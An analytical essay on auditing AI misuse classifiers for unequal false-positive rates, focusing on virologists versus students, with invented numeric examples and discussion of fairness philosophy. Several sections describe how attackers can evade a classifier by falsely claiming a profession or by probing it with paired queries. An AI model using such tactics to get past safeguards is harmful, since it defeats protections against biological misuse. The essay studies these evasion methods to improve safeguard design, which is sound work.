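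When a classifier blocks a request, the developer never finds out what the user would have done with the answer, just as a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Lenders do see whether the borrowers they approve repay, but developers usually learn nothing about the outcome even when they allow a request. A virologist who gets her answer leaves the chat, and an attacker might act years later, with no visible connection to the conversation.

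The main exceptions are accounts that someone investigates, and investigators don't choose them at random. Anthropic based one study of cyber misuse on 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. This sample is useful for studying the attackers a company catches, but it leaves out those who escaped notice. It also leaves out honest users whom the same safeguards stopped, because Anthropic judged that every account in it had broken the rules.

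Appeals also provide labels, but they overrepresent people who notice the block, can write a convincing explanation and think the model is worth the trouble. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 500 researchers at large universities and 500 at small institutes abroad. If 20% of the university researchers appeal and 2% of the others do, the developer will hear of 100 mistakes at universities and 10 at small institutes, and might conclude that false positives mostly affect large universities. Appeals probably also make blocks in general look more mistaken than they are, because people planning attacks have good reason not to invite scrutiny, and those who do appeal will lie.

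Barocas and colleagues warn that even a carefully planned audit produces meaningless results if its labels are wrong in ways nobody can identify. One way to avoid this is to report a range instead of a single figure. D'Amour describes how Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues do this for decisions like loans by calculating the result twice, once assuming every unknown case would have turned out well and once assuming every one would have turned out badly.

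The same calculation works for blocks. Suppose the virologists in one country send 1,000 requests. The classifier passes 800, all of them benign, and blocks 200. The developer investigates 20 of the blocked requests and finds that 18 were benign.

- If the other 180 were all harmful, the false-positive rate is 18 / 818, or about 2%.
- If they were all benign, it is 198 / 998, or about 20%.

A range from 2% to 20% is of little use, and whether the developer can narrow it depends heavily on how it chose its 20 cases. If they came from appeals, it can report only the full range. If it drew them at random from the 200 blocked requests, it can infer that between 70% and 97% of those requests were benign, which narrows the false-positive rate to between about 15% and 20%. Twenty random investigations would therefore be more useful for estimating the rate than hundreds of appeals. Investigators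 would still need to be able to discover the purpose of each request, and Anthropic did not claim to have done this in the five biology cases, although it studied the accounts closely.

D'Amour also describes narrowing the range by randomly assigning cases to two decision systems that are both in use, since each reveals some outcomes that the other would hide. This helps a lender, because every additional loan produces a repayment record. But a developer that randomly unblocked some virology requests would take on more risk and usually learn nothing about what the users wanted.

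The more promising approach is to start with people whose purpose is already known, as Campbell and colleagues did with their students. An auditor could ask a vaccine laboratory for a month of its ordinary questions and run them through the classifier. Every block would then be an error by the purpose standard, and no one would have to appeal. However, laboratories willing to take part may not be typical, and the method can measure only false positives.

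### Which users to compare

An audit also needs groups to compare. Barocas and colleagues, using face-analysis software as their example, distinguish social categories, such as race and gender, from observable properties, such as skin tone and hairstyle. Social categories matter because people suffer injustice on account of them, but an auditor often has to ask about them or guess. Observable properties are easier to record, though they may matter mainly as proxies for something else.

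Groupings for misuse classifiers raise the same difficulty:

| Grouping | What a gap could reveal | What the grouping can stand in for |
|---|---|---|
| Field of work | Subjects that the classifier confuses with misuse or that the policy restricts | Type of institution, since few places work with the most dangerous pathogens |
| Type of institution | Different treatment of the same work at, say, a university, a start-up and a military laboratory | Country, field and wealth |
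| Country | The effect of access rules, or suspicion attached to a location | Language and national origin |
| Language | Requests that the classifier understands poorly | Country and schooling |
| Protected traits, such as national origin | Possible discrimination | Little, but auditors may try to guess these traits from names, language or country |

Country is easy to record and easy to misread. A virologist born in Iran who works in Boston shares a country with her American colleagues and a national origin with people in Tehran. If a system treated Iranian-born scientists worse wherever they lived, a comparison by country could miss it entirely. Countries where a developer offers no service hardly appear in its data, so a classifier audit would find no wrongful blocks in places where researchers can't even open an account. Some users from those places will appear under another country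 because they have hidden their location. (One published result on geography doesn't bear on this question. *RefusalBench* found no significant link between jurisdiction and refusals, but it compared the places where the models' providers are based, not where their users live.)

Protected traits are the hardest to study. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 in June, Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, and an auditor would have the same trouble. Barocas and colleagues prefer asking people about their group membership to guessing it from observable properties, because guesses can be wrong and can impose a label that the person rejects. They add that some people may not want such an evaluation done at all, since a dataset of group membership can itself do harm. A list of virologists by national origin and the pathogen they study would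 be an obvious example. Privacy limits on user data are a further obstacle.

Proxies can still be useful if the auditor is clear about what they show. If blocks are more common for requests in Portuguese, the classifier may understand Portuguese badly, or Brazilian scientists may ask more often about dangerous tropical viruses. Barocas and colleagues give a comparable example from the US standards agency NIST, which found that face-recognition systems more often failed to match two photographs of the same person when that person was Asian. NIST noted that this might have been because the time between the two photographs differed by group.

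An auditor can separate such causes by holding everything else constant, for instance by translating the same virology questions into several languages. But controlled tests can also hide disparities. Barocas and colleagues point out that poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test that used only well-lit photographs would miss the disparity. Similarly, an auditor who translated only short textbook questions might find no gap between languages and miss a large one in long laboratory protocols.

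### Why start with occupation

Field of work is the most direct grouping because it is closest to what the classifier processes. A virologist's requests contain virology whichever country she lives in, and the benchmarks show that blocks vary with subject and task. Engineers can also act on a gap between fields. If the classifier often blocks permitted requests from protein designers, they can add harmless examples of protein design to the training data, but they wouldn't know where to begin with a gap between countries. People are also probably more willing to state their profession than their ethnicity, though anyone, including an extortionist, can falsely claim a profession.

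However, occupation can hide unequal treatment within a profession. In this invented example, the classifier flags virologists in country B six times as often as those in country A:

| Benign requests flagged | Virology | Other work | All work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 of 900 (10%) | 91 of 9,100 (1%) | 181 of 10,000 (1.8%) |
| Country B | 60 of 100 (60%) | 99 of 9,900 (1%) | 159 of 10,000 (1.6%) |
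| Both | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 190 of 19,000 (1%) | 340 of 20,000 (1.7%) |

An audit by occupation would report 15% for virologists, which describes neither country well. An audit by country would find that users in country B fare slightly better. Only an audit that combines the two would find the virologists whom the classifier blocks more often than not. The same could happen with institutions, if a classifier passed requests that mention a famous university and blocked the same requests from an unknown institute. Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting results for both single factors and combinations, the approach that made Gender Shades effective.

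As groups are defined by more attributes, each soon has too little data to compare. With 60 flags in 100 requests, the true rate for country B's virologists could be between about 50% and 69%, which is precise enough to establish the gap. But ten fields, five types of institution, 50 countries and ten languages would make 25,000 combinations, most of which would contain no virologists. Barocas and colleagues therefore distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible disparities, from confirmatory ones, which test a stated hypothesis and have to account for every other factor that could explain the result. They consider confirmatory evaluations feasible mainly for a few important groups.

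An auditor of a misuse classifier could first compare error rates by field, then divide only the fields with high rates by country and type of institution. If virologists in one country had an unusually high error rate, the auditor could send the same requests from accounts that differ only in stated country or employer. A difference in block rates would show that the system responds to the affiliation itself, but not whether the developer has a good reason for it.

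## What equal false-positive rates would cost in missed attacks

Once an audit shows that a classifier wrongly blocks virologists more often than students, the developer has to decide whether to close the gap. The quickest way is to give virologists a separate, higher threshold, but that would also let more attacks through. The increase depends on how closely virologists' harmless requests resemble attacks and how easily an attacker can pass for a virologist.

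### Equal false-positive rates and equalized odds

Let A be the group a request comes from. Let Y be 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it is benign, and let F be 1 if the classifier flags it. Two groups, a and b, have equal false-positive rates when

P(F = 1 | A = a, Y = 0) = P(F = 1 | A = b, Y = 0)

In words, a benign request is equally likely to be flagged whichever group sent it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a stricter standard called equalized odds, which adds a second condition:

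P(F = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = P(F = 1 | A = b, Y = 1)

Under equalized odds, the classifier also catches the same share of harmful requests in each group, so the false-negative rates match too.

Hardt, Price and Srebro wanted equalized odds to replace demographic parity, an older standard that requires a system to flag the same share of each group. Equalized odds always permits a perfect classifier, but demographic parity would rule one out if attacks made up a larger share of virology requests than of student requests, because the classifier would flag a larger share of the virology requests.

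Research on AI safeguards usually needs neither condition, because it measures errors for everyone together. For example, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) measures both kinds of error over all inputs, without separating them by group.

### Why the rates can't all match

People often want a flag to mean the same thing for everyone. The usual measure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged requests that are harmful. It was about 18% in the earlier invented table of four outcomes.

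*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The company behind the tool replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups, meaning that its positive predictive value (PPV) was equal. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true, and that equal PPV made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable because the groups had different recorded reoffending rates.

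Her argument takes a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose a group sends N requests and a share p of them, the base rate, is harmful. The classifier catches pN(1 − FNR) of those, where FNR is the false-negative rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the (1 − p)N benign requests gives the false-positive rate (FPR):

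FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and false-negative rate, their false-positive rates are proportional to p / (1 − p), the number of harmful requests per benign one. Groups with different base rates must then have different false-positive rates. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPVs and false-negative rates, the false-positive rate for black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

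For misuse the ratio could be far larger. Suppose there is one attack for every 1,000 benign virology requests and one for every 100,000 benign student requests. Equal PPVs and equal false-negative rates would then make virologists' false-positive rate 100 times as high as students'. If a developer insisted on equal error rates instead, a flag on a virologist would be far more likely to be right than a flag on a student. The exception, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out, is a classifier that makes no mistakes, because its false-positive rate is zero for everyone, whatever the base rates.

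Equalizing PPVs instead of error rates can also have strange results. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows that when a decision-maker must equalize PPVs across groups, the best rule sometimes selects the lowest-scoring members of one group and skips the highest-scoring ones. A misuse classifier following such a rule would block a group's least suspicious requests and allow its most suspicious ones.

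The identity doesn't explain every gap, though. Nobody knows the base rates for biological misuse, and false-positive rates can differ even when base rates are the same. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the second point with two hypothetical populations that have the same average risk. One has more people with very high scores, so a single threshold produces more false positives there.

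### The price of a lenient threshold

Virologists are likely to have this second problem, since their harmless requests look more like attacks. In an invented example, a classifier's scores for each kind of request follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 for students' harmless requests, 1.5 for virologists' harmless requests and 3 for harmful requests. Students send 90,000 harmless requests and virologists send 10,000.

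With a threshold of 2 for everyone, the classifier flags 2.3% of the students' requests and 30.9% of the virologists', for an overall false-positive rate of 5.1%. It misses 15.9% of attacks, whichever group they appear to come from.

To bring the virologists' false-positive rate down to 2.3%, the developer has to set their threshold at 3.5, two standard deviations above their average score. The average attack scores below that, so the classifier would miss 69.1% of attacks presented as virology. In return, it would wrongly block about 2,900 fewer of the virologists' 10,000 requests.

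The developer could stop partway:

| Virologists' threshold | Virologists' false-positive rate | Attacks missed when presented as virology |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 30.9% | 15.9% |
| 2.34 | 20% | 25.5% |
| 2.78 | 10% | 41.4% |
| 3.14 | 5% | 55.8% |
| 3.50 | 2.3% | 69.1% |

Fully equalizing false-positive rates lets many more attacks through, mainly because of the final reductions in the virologists' rate. Lowering that rate from 30.9% to 20% spares virologists roughly 110 wrongful blocks for each extra percentage point of missed attacks, while lowering it from 5% to 2.3% spares them only about 20.

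These figures depend entirely on the distance between the bell curves, which I chose and a developer would have to measure. Evidence from criminal justice shows that equalizing error rates can do much less harm. Corbett-Davies and colleagues built a risk model from the records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared rules that would each detain 30% of them before trial. A single threshold would have detained 32% of the black defendants who committed no violent crime, compared with 14% of the white ones. Equalizing those rates would have raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%.

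Two differences help explain the gap between 7% and the invented figures. The Florida rules kept the number of detainees fixed, so releasing more black defendants meant detaining more white ones, some of whom would otherwise have committed crimes. Also, anyone can claim to work in a virology lab to get a chatbot's more lenient threshold, but defendants can't change their race to get theirs.

### Attackers choose their group

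*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this behaviour as a game between two players. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and may then change his features, at a cost, before Jury classifies him. He does so only if acceptance is worth more to him than the change costs. For example, if a school favours children from homes with many books, parents can buy books that nobody reads.

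Some changes that help an attacker evade a filter also defeat his purpose. A spammer who removes the link to his malware may get past the filter, but the message no longer delivers the malware. Similarly, an attacker who asks a vaguer question about a virus gets a vaguer answer. But he can claim to be a virologist in one sentence without changing the question.

Suppose 100 attackers use the invented system, half of them posing as students and half as virologists. With a threshold of 2 for students and 3.5 for virologists, the classifier misses about 43 attacks. Once the attackers learn that virologists get a higher threshold, they all pose as virologists, and the classifier misses about 69.

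If users can claim to belong to any group without being checked, every attacker will claim to belong to the group with the higher threshold. A lower threshold for students then stops no attacks and blocks only honest students. The developer could raise the students' threshold to match without missing any more attacks. In this simple model, a developer that can't check claims does best with one threshold for everyone.

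Sorting requests by topic instead of by claimed profession doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker asking how to alter a virus is asking about virology and would qualify for the lenient threshold without lying.

Much of the research on fairness and gaming assumes that people can't lie about which group they belong to. In *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) let people misreport their income or number of dependents but not their group, and *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) also treats group membership as fixed. This assumption is reasonable for race in a lending decision, but anyone can type a false profession into a chat window, so guarantees from this research don't directly apply there.

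Keeping the lenient threshold secret would help only for a while. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues note that details can leak and outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions. An attacker could send the same borderline question with and without a claimed profession and compare the results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) argues that secrecy leads users to try to learn the classifier and then use what they learn to game it.

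### Equality by blocking more students

The developer can also equalize the rates without helping virologists, by leaving their threshold at 2 and lowering the students' to 0.5. Both groups then have a false-positive rate of 30.9%, and the classifier wrongly blocks about 27,800 student requests instead of 2,000.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, meaning that a system becomes more equal by making some people worse off. They found that many fairness methods allow it because these methods measure only the gap between groups. Levelling down sometimes has a separate benefit, but here the security benefit would be limited. Although the classifier would miss only 0.6% of attacks presented as student questions, attackers could pose as virologists and still get through 15.9% of the time, as before.

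Equalized odds requires both error rates, false positives and missed attacks, to be the same for every group. The classifier separates attacks from students' questions much better than from virologists', and no pair of useful thresholds meets that requirement. Hardt, Price and Srebro show that a developer can still match the rates by adding randomness, but the system can then do no better for students than it does for virologists.

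Suppose the developer wants a 2.3% false-positive rate for everyone and an equal catch rate across groups. At that false-positive rate, it can catch only 30.9% of attacks presented as virology, so it must also catch 30.9% of those presented as student questions, down from 84.1%. It could do this by blocking about 2.3% of student requests at random and using a threshold of about 3.55 for the rest. Students would face as many wrongful blocks as before, nearly all of them now random, and many more attacks would get through.

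Hardt, Price and Srebro see an advantage in tying performance to the worst-served group, because it gives the decision-maker a reason to build a better classifier for that group. This works well for a bank, which loses money until its predictions improve. But if a developer missed more attacks in the meantime, much of the harm would fall on the attackers' victims.

Equal false-positive rates achieved by making a classifier stricter may not last. Estornell and colleagues studied classifiers that don't use a person's group as an input and become fairer by accepting fewer people. When people could change their features in response, these classifiers often ended up less fair than the ones they replaced, because the advantaged people they newly excluded could more easily change their features and be accepted again. Similarly, students whose questions scored just over a stricter threshold might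 reword them and get an answer, while virologists whose questions scored much higher could not.

A gap in false-positive rates can also shrink without any change in what the classifier flags. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* observes that a group's false-positive rate falls when the group gains harmless members and the number of wrongful decisions stays the same. If the developer counted 20,000 undergraduate questions about viruses as virology, and the classifier flagged 2.3% of them, the measured rate for virology would drop from 30.9% to 11.8%, but working virologists would have just as many harmless questions refused as before.

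Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equality. For a misuse classifier, this could mean capping every profession's false-positive rate at 10%. The rate for students is already within that limit, so nothing changes for them. For virologists, the classifier would need a threshold of 2.78, at which it would miss 41.4% of attacks presented as virology. The cap prevents pointless harm to students, but the developer still has to decide whether the extra missed attacks are acceptable.

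### Where the costs put the threshold

One way to decide is to compare the harm of each error. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the expected cost of using a classifier as

expected cost = p × FNR × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × FPR × (cost of a wrongful block)

The best threshold makes this sum as small as possible. That threshold falls as misses become more harmful, and rises as attackers become rarer or wrongful blocks become more harmful. If missing an attack is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless request, the developer should block any single request with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being an attack.

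Few people could say whether the right figure is 100,000 or a million. A missed request does harm only if the answer helps the attacker, the attack succeeds and the attacker couldn't have found the same help elsewhere. The harm from a block also varies. A student who gets an adequate answer from a fallback model loses almost nothing, while a virologist might lose a day's work.

For virologists in the invented example, the cheapest threshold is

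t = 2.25 + ln(B / M) / 1.5

where B is the number of benign virology requests for each attack, M is the harm of a miss measured in wrongful blocks, and ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the threshold, with the resulting false-positive rate for virologists in brackets:

| Harm of one missed attack | One attack per 10,000 benign requests | One attack per million benign requests |
|---|---|---|
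| 10,000 wrongful blocks | 2.25 (23%) | 5.32 (under 0.01%) |
| 100,000 wrongful blocks | 0.71 (78%) | 3.79 (1.1%) |
| 1 million wrongful blocks | −0.82 (99%) | 2.25 (23%) |

Depending on the assumptions, the developer should block almost every virology question or almost none. With one attack per 10,000 benign requests, a threshold of 2 does the least total harm if a missed attack is about 15,000 times as bad as a wrongful block. That threshold blocks 31% of virologists' harmless requests. If a missed attack is only about 1,500 times as bad, the best threshold is 3.5, which blocks 2%. Two reasonable people could easily differ by a factor of ten on the harm of a missed biological attack.

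Provost and Fawcett recommend keeping every classifier that would be best under some set of assumptions about costs and base rates, so that the operator can switch when better estimates arrive. Their method can't supply those estimates, and there may never be enough cases of catastrophic misuse to provide them.

Weighing missed attacks against false positives doesn't automatically favour one score threshold for everyone, either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that, if fairness is ignored, the policy that best protects the public applies a single threshold to the *probability* of harm, but the same score can imply different probabilities for different groups. In the invented example, a score of 2 is much weaker evidence against a virologist than against a student, because virologists' harmless requests often score that high.

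Suppose attacks are equally common relative to benign requests in both groups, and a threshold of 2 is best for students. The best threshold for virologists would then be 3.25, which gives them a false-positive rate of 4%. Even a developer with no interest in fairness would therefore close most of the gap in false-positive rates, provided that attackers didn't respond by posing as virologists. That risk is the strongest objection to a lenient threshold in this example.

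### Narrowing the gap without moving thresholds

A more accurate classifier can narrow the gap in false-positive rates without missing more attacks. Suppose the developer retrains the classifier on more examples of legitimate virology, and the average score of virologists' benign requests falls from 1.5 to 0.75 while attacks score as before. With the threshold still at 2, the virologists' false-positive rate drops from 30.9% to 10.6%, and the classifier still misses 15.9% of attacks. If the average fell to 0, the gap would disappear with no increase in missed attacks. In practice, retraining on legitimate virology could also lower the scores of some attacks, so the developer would have to measure both error rates again.

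For some systems, retraining is the only option. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested monitors that rate how suspicious records of AI activity are, with a maximum score of 10. In one set-up, a monitor running on Google's Gemma 4 gave 63% of the benign records a 10. No threshold can separate those records from harmful ones with the same score, so the operator has to flag all of them or flag nothing.

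More information about the user can also help if attackers can't easily fake it. Wybitul argues that institutional affiliations and official certifications meet this condition better than anything a user types. In terms of the Jury and Contestant game, an identity check makes lying harder, so the developer can give verified virologists a higher threshold without giving it to every attacker.

An audit can help a developer choose between these remedies. In the invented example, the subgroup AUC (the measure Borkan and colleagues used for toxicity classifiers) is 0.98 for students and 0.86 for virologists. A lenient threshold for virologists would therefore miss many attacks, and better training data might help more. The developer could leave every threshold where it is and improve the training data instead.

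## Whether an unequal burden is unfair when the danger is catastrophic

Better training data may eventually narrow the gap between virologists and students, but until then the classifier will keep blocking virologists more often. A virologist who objects could mean that the developer should have answered her question, regardless of how it handled anyone else's, or that it treats virologists worse than students. Deborah Hellman, a law professor, calls the first complaint non-comparative and the second comparative. An audit of error rates by group bears mainly on the comparative complaint, and philosophers disagree about whether unequal error rates are unfair at all. Most of them had bail decisions or police stops in mind, not misuse classifiers, so applying their arguments to virologists requires care.

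### A fair procedure with unequal error rates

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a perfectly fair procedure can produce unequal error rates. In his main example, each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Suppose the coins land exactly in proportion to their labels:

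| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with a 12.5% chance | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with a 40% chance |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positives (predicted heads, landed tails) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| False negatives (predicted tails, landed heads) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

In Hedden's example, the algorithm ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant fact about each person, and no other method would predict better. Room B has more errors only because its coins are closer to 50–50. The base rates are equal, so the problem Chouldechova identified doesn't cause the difference. Hedden concludes that fairness doesn't require equal false-positive rates. Of the 11 statistical tests he considers, the example rules out all except calibration, which requires a given score to imply the same probability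 in every group.

Virologists are in much the same position as the people in room B, because their harmless questions resemble an attacker's. A higher false-positive rate for virologists is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a developer has treated them unfairly.

However, a misuse classifier may not meet the standard that Hedden keeps. The coins in his example are correctly labeled, but a developer with almost no confirmed attacks can't check whether a score implies the same danger for a virologist as for a student. In the earlier bell-curve example, a request that scores 2 is about 6.5 times as likely to be an attack if it comes from a student, when attacks are equally rare in both groups. A single threshold would therefore be stricter on virologists.

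Hedden acknowledges that race and gender, unlike a room, shape people's lives and the facts an algorithm uses. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the reply *People Are Not Coins* accepts that fairness doesn't always require these statistical tests but argues that some widely used systems might still have to pass them. The disagreement matters less for an audit because Hedden also allows that unequal error rates can be some evidence of unfairness.

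### Would she be better off as a student?

*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) offers a more practical test. A lecturer grades two sections of a course by the same standard, and 80% of the Bs she gives in each section are correct. In section 1, 20 students deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. She gives 10 Bs in section 1, two of them to students who deserved an A, and 20 Bs in section 2, four of them to students who deserved an A. So she gives a B to 10% of the students who deserved an A in section 1 and to 40% of those in section 2.

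One of the four, Filbert, complains that she graded his section unfairly. Long replies that a B in section 1 was just as likely to be wrong, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in that section, and therefore no complaint about how she treated his own. He can still complain that his grade is wrong.

If a classifier uses only the text, it also blocks the virologist's question about surface proteins when a student sends it, so she would gain nothing by being a student. But if it allows the question from a university account and blocks it from a private one, the private account's owner has a reason to prefer being in the other group, and the developer can no longer rely on Long's argument.

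The test is less convincing for professions than for course sections. Filbert's section did not influence his essay, but a virologist's profession largely determines what she asks. A rule against questions about viral proteins applies to everyone, but it doesn't hinder a history student's work.

Long can take account of this difference through the harm that errors do. He argues that a fair threshold gives proper weight to each kind of error, and that different thresholds can be justified, or even required, when errors hurt one group more. In the simplest version, the developer should block a request when the probability of an attack exceeds

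p = b / (b + m)

where b is the harm of a wrongful block and m the harm of a missed attack. If a missed attack is again 100,000 times as bad as wrongly blocking a student, the limit for students' requests is about 1 in 100,000. Suppose a wrongful block does a virologist 50 times as much harm, because the fallback model can't do her work. The limit for her requests then rises to about 1 in 2,000. This argument for leniency would hold even if both groups had the same false-positive rate, though it assumes that the developer can tell who is a virologist.

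Long also notes that each error may do more harm when a community suffers many of them. A virologist whose question is blocked can ask a colleague for help, but not if the classifier blocks nearly everyone in her field.

Long thinks people may be able to complain that a procedure is needlessly inaccurate for everyone, while Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), doubts that anyone has a right to the best available tool. This disagreement bears on Fable 5's launch, where Anthropic chose a broad block on biology over a later release with a more precise safeguard. On Long's view, biologists might have had a complaint even if the safeguard had blocked every field equally. But a delay would have left them without the model in the meantime, so it isn't clear that Anthropic's choice made them worse off.

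### When a gap is a warning

Hellman gives more weight to error rates than Hedden or Long does. She argues that a score's accuracy bears on what a decision-maker should believe, but that what to do also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In her example, a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby after someone finds a bat in the house. The baby almost certainly doesn't have rabies, but the disease is fatal without early treatment. A developer that blocks a question it thinks is probably harmless can appeal to similar reasoning. Hellman says that a system for spotting terrorists at airports is likely to have a high false-positive rate, because a miss can be deadly.

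In her view, fairness between groups means balancing the two kinds of error in the same way for each group. As a rough check, she compares the groups' ratios of false-positive rate to false-negative rate. With a single threshold of 2 in the bell-curve example, that ratio is about 0.14 for students and 1.9 for virologists.

Hellman accepts that such a difference doesn't prove unfairness, since the same rule can produce different ratios when the evidence about two groups differs. But she thinks it should be investigated, for two reasons. The data may be wrong, as when arrest records reflect where police patrol as well as who commits crimes. Or the data may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice. If poor schools lead people to drop out, and an algorithm counts dropping out against them, they suffer twice for the same wrong, which Hellman calls compounding injustice.

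Hellman's worry about data applies easily to virologists, because the people who wrote or labelled the training examples may have misjudged ordinary laboratory work. Her idea of compounding injustice is harder to apply, because virologists haven't been mistreated as a profession, and she says her reasons are less likely to hold for groups without a history of disadvantage.

But some virologists do belong to such groups. Suppose a country has few well-known research institutes because of a long history of exploitation, and a classifier treats an unknown institute as a sign of risk. A scientist at such an institute would lose access to a research tool because of a disadvantage she already had.

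Hellman also argues that a benefit to other people can't cancel unfairness to those a system judges. In her example, many well-prepared men get low marks on an exam, which helps unprepared men who never took it by weakening their competition for jobs. She argues that this doesn't make the exam fair to the men who took it. Similarly, blocking virologists may make everyone safer, and that could make the burden worth imposing. But it doesn't make the burden fairly shared, because students get the same protection with almost none of the burden.

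### What security screening can justify

The case for burdening a few people to prevent a disaster has a close parallel in the debate about profiling. Risse and Zeckhauser, in *Racial Profiling* (2004), argue that police can sometimes justifiably use race in deciding whom to stop or search. They condemn police abuse and searching any group more than the search's goal requires. Their defence assumes that membership in certain groups correlates significantly with certain crimes, and that searching those groups more often prevents more crime than other measures would for the same disruption and expense. If either assumption is false, they say, the moral question doesn't arise.

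Nobody has shown that the assumption about prevention holds for misuse classifiers. An attacker can pose as a student or switch to a model that refuses less often, such as DeepSeek-V3.1. If the restricted model offers an attacker nothing he can't get elsewhere, blocking a virologist burdens the virologist without making anyone safer. Anthropic believes its strongest models do give attackers something extra, and if that is true, the argument for blocking is much stronger.

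Airport screening, the easiest comparison, understates the burden. A passenger who is searched usually still catches her flight. A virologist whose question falls under a policy block can't get past it by showing that she is harmless, and she may face the same block tomorrow. Risse and Zeckhauser say that profiling becomes more controversial as the burden grows, as the threat becomes less immediate and as people have less reason to expect profiling. Virologists can at least expect Fable 5.1 to block them, because Anthropic has announced the restriction.

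Risse and Zeckhauser also limit their argument to security, where officers often have to decide quickly or deal with large numbers of people. In most other areas, they think there is a strong case for using much more information about each person. Developers screen enormous numbers of requests, which helps to justify an automatic first block. But that volume does little to justify blocking the same scientist for the fiftieth time, when the scientist may have an employer and a publication record that someone could check.

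Critics of the 2004 paper focus on what profiling does to its targets. Risse and Zeckhauser think most of the resentment profiling causes comes from underlying racism, so that each stop adds little harm. Lever (2005), in *Why Racial Profiling is Hard to Justify*, replies that publicly linking black people with crime is likely to worsen the harms of racism. Her objection has less force for virologists, who face no comparable stigma as a profession, though it could have more for a virologist from a country the public already associates with weapons programs.

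Williams (2010), in *Risse and Zeckhauser on Racial Profiling*, objects to acting on a mere correlation. He imagines a society in which platinum blondes have a higher rate of a serious sexually transmitted disease, and argues that doctors still shouldn't profile them, because being blonde doesn't cause the disease. His objection applies less to knowledge of viruses, which an attacker needs to build a biological weapon, than to nationality, which is closer to hair colour.

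### A chosen and unprotected profession

A developer might reply that nobody has to become a virologist. Anti-discrimination law protects traits such as race and sex but usually not occupation, and people who work with explosives accept restrictions that others don't face.

A principle in Mogensen's *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice* partly supports this reply. Mogensen argues that, other things being equal, it is wrong to treat someone worse because a trait suggests how they are likely to act, if they are responsible neither for the trait nor for its being used against them. The wrong is usually minor, and good reasons can outweigh it, but it becomes serious when it adds to a larger pattern of similar treatment. Mogensen contrasts racial profiling with a drug-courier profile that picks out passengers who pay in cash, check no luggage and make frequent short trips to cities where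 drugs come from. Few people think that profile is unjust. A classifier that flags questions about viruses is more like the courier profile than racial profiling, because it responds to what people do.

Virologists' choice of profession only partly justifies the burden on them. Many chose their field long before AI companies restricted help with it, and governments pay people to study dangerous viruses because the public needs the research. The comparison with explosives also supports virologists in one respect, because a licence lets qualified people work with explosives.

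A block aimed at a profession can also fall mainly on one nationality. Lassa fever is a dangerous viral disease that spreads in West Africa, so scientists there have good reason to study it. If a classifier blocked questions about the Lassa virus, scientists in Boston and Nigeria would face the same block, so the classifier would pass Long's test. Yet most of the burden might fall on West African scientists. Hellman's concern about disadvantaged groups helps explain why an auditor should look into such a pattern even if the classifier has no data on users' nationality.

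Using nationality directly is easier to criticize. Nobody is responsible for where they were born, so Mogensen's principle would count against treating a scientist as more likely to be an attacker because of their nationality. The principle would apply even if the developer kept the practice secret, while arguments based on public stigma have trouble explaining why a secret practice would be wrong. Rules that exclude whole countries from a service raise a related problem, although they may rest on export law or diplomacy rather than a judgement about the individual.

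Lacking an institution is harder to classify, because one independent researcher may have left a university by choice while another never had a realistic chance of a post. A developer that treats both as suspicious is relying on a trait that only one of them chose. Nobody has yet published block rates by nationality or institution, so these concerns are reasons to check for gaps but don't show that any exist.

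### What the people who bear the cost are owed

A town may be right to flood a farmer's field to save hundreds of houses, but most people would say it owes the farmer for his crop. A developer could likewise be right to block a virologist and still owe her something, since she bears a burden for everyone's safety.

Hedden comes close to this view when he discusses traffic. A charge for driving in a city at rush hour takes a larger share of income from poor drivers than from rich ones. He suggests keeping the charge, without complicated exemptions, and cutting income tax for low earners. Similarly, a developer could keep an accurate classifier and find other ways to help the people it blocks.

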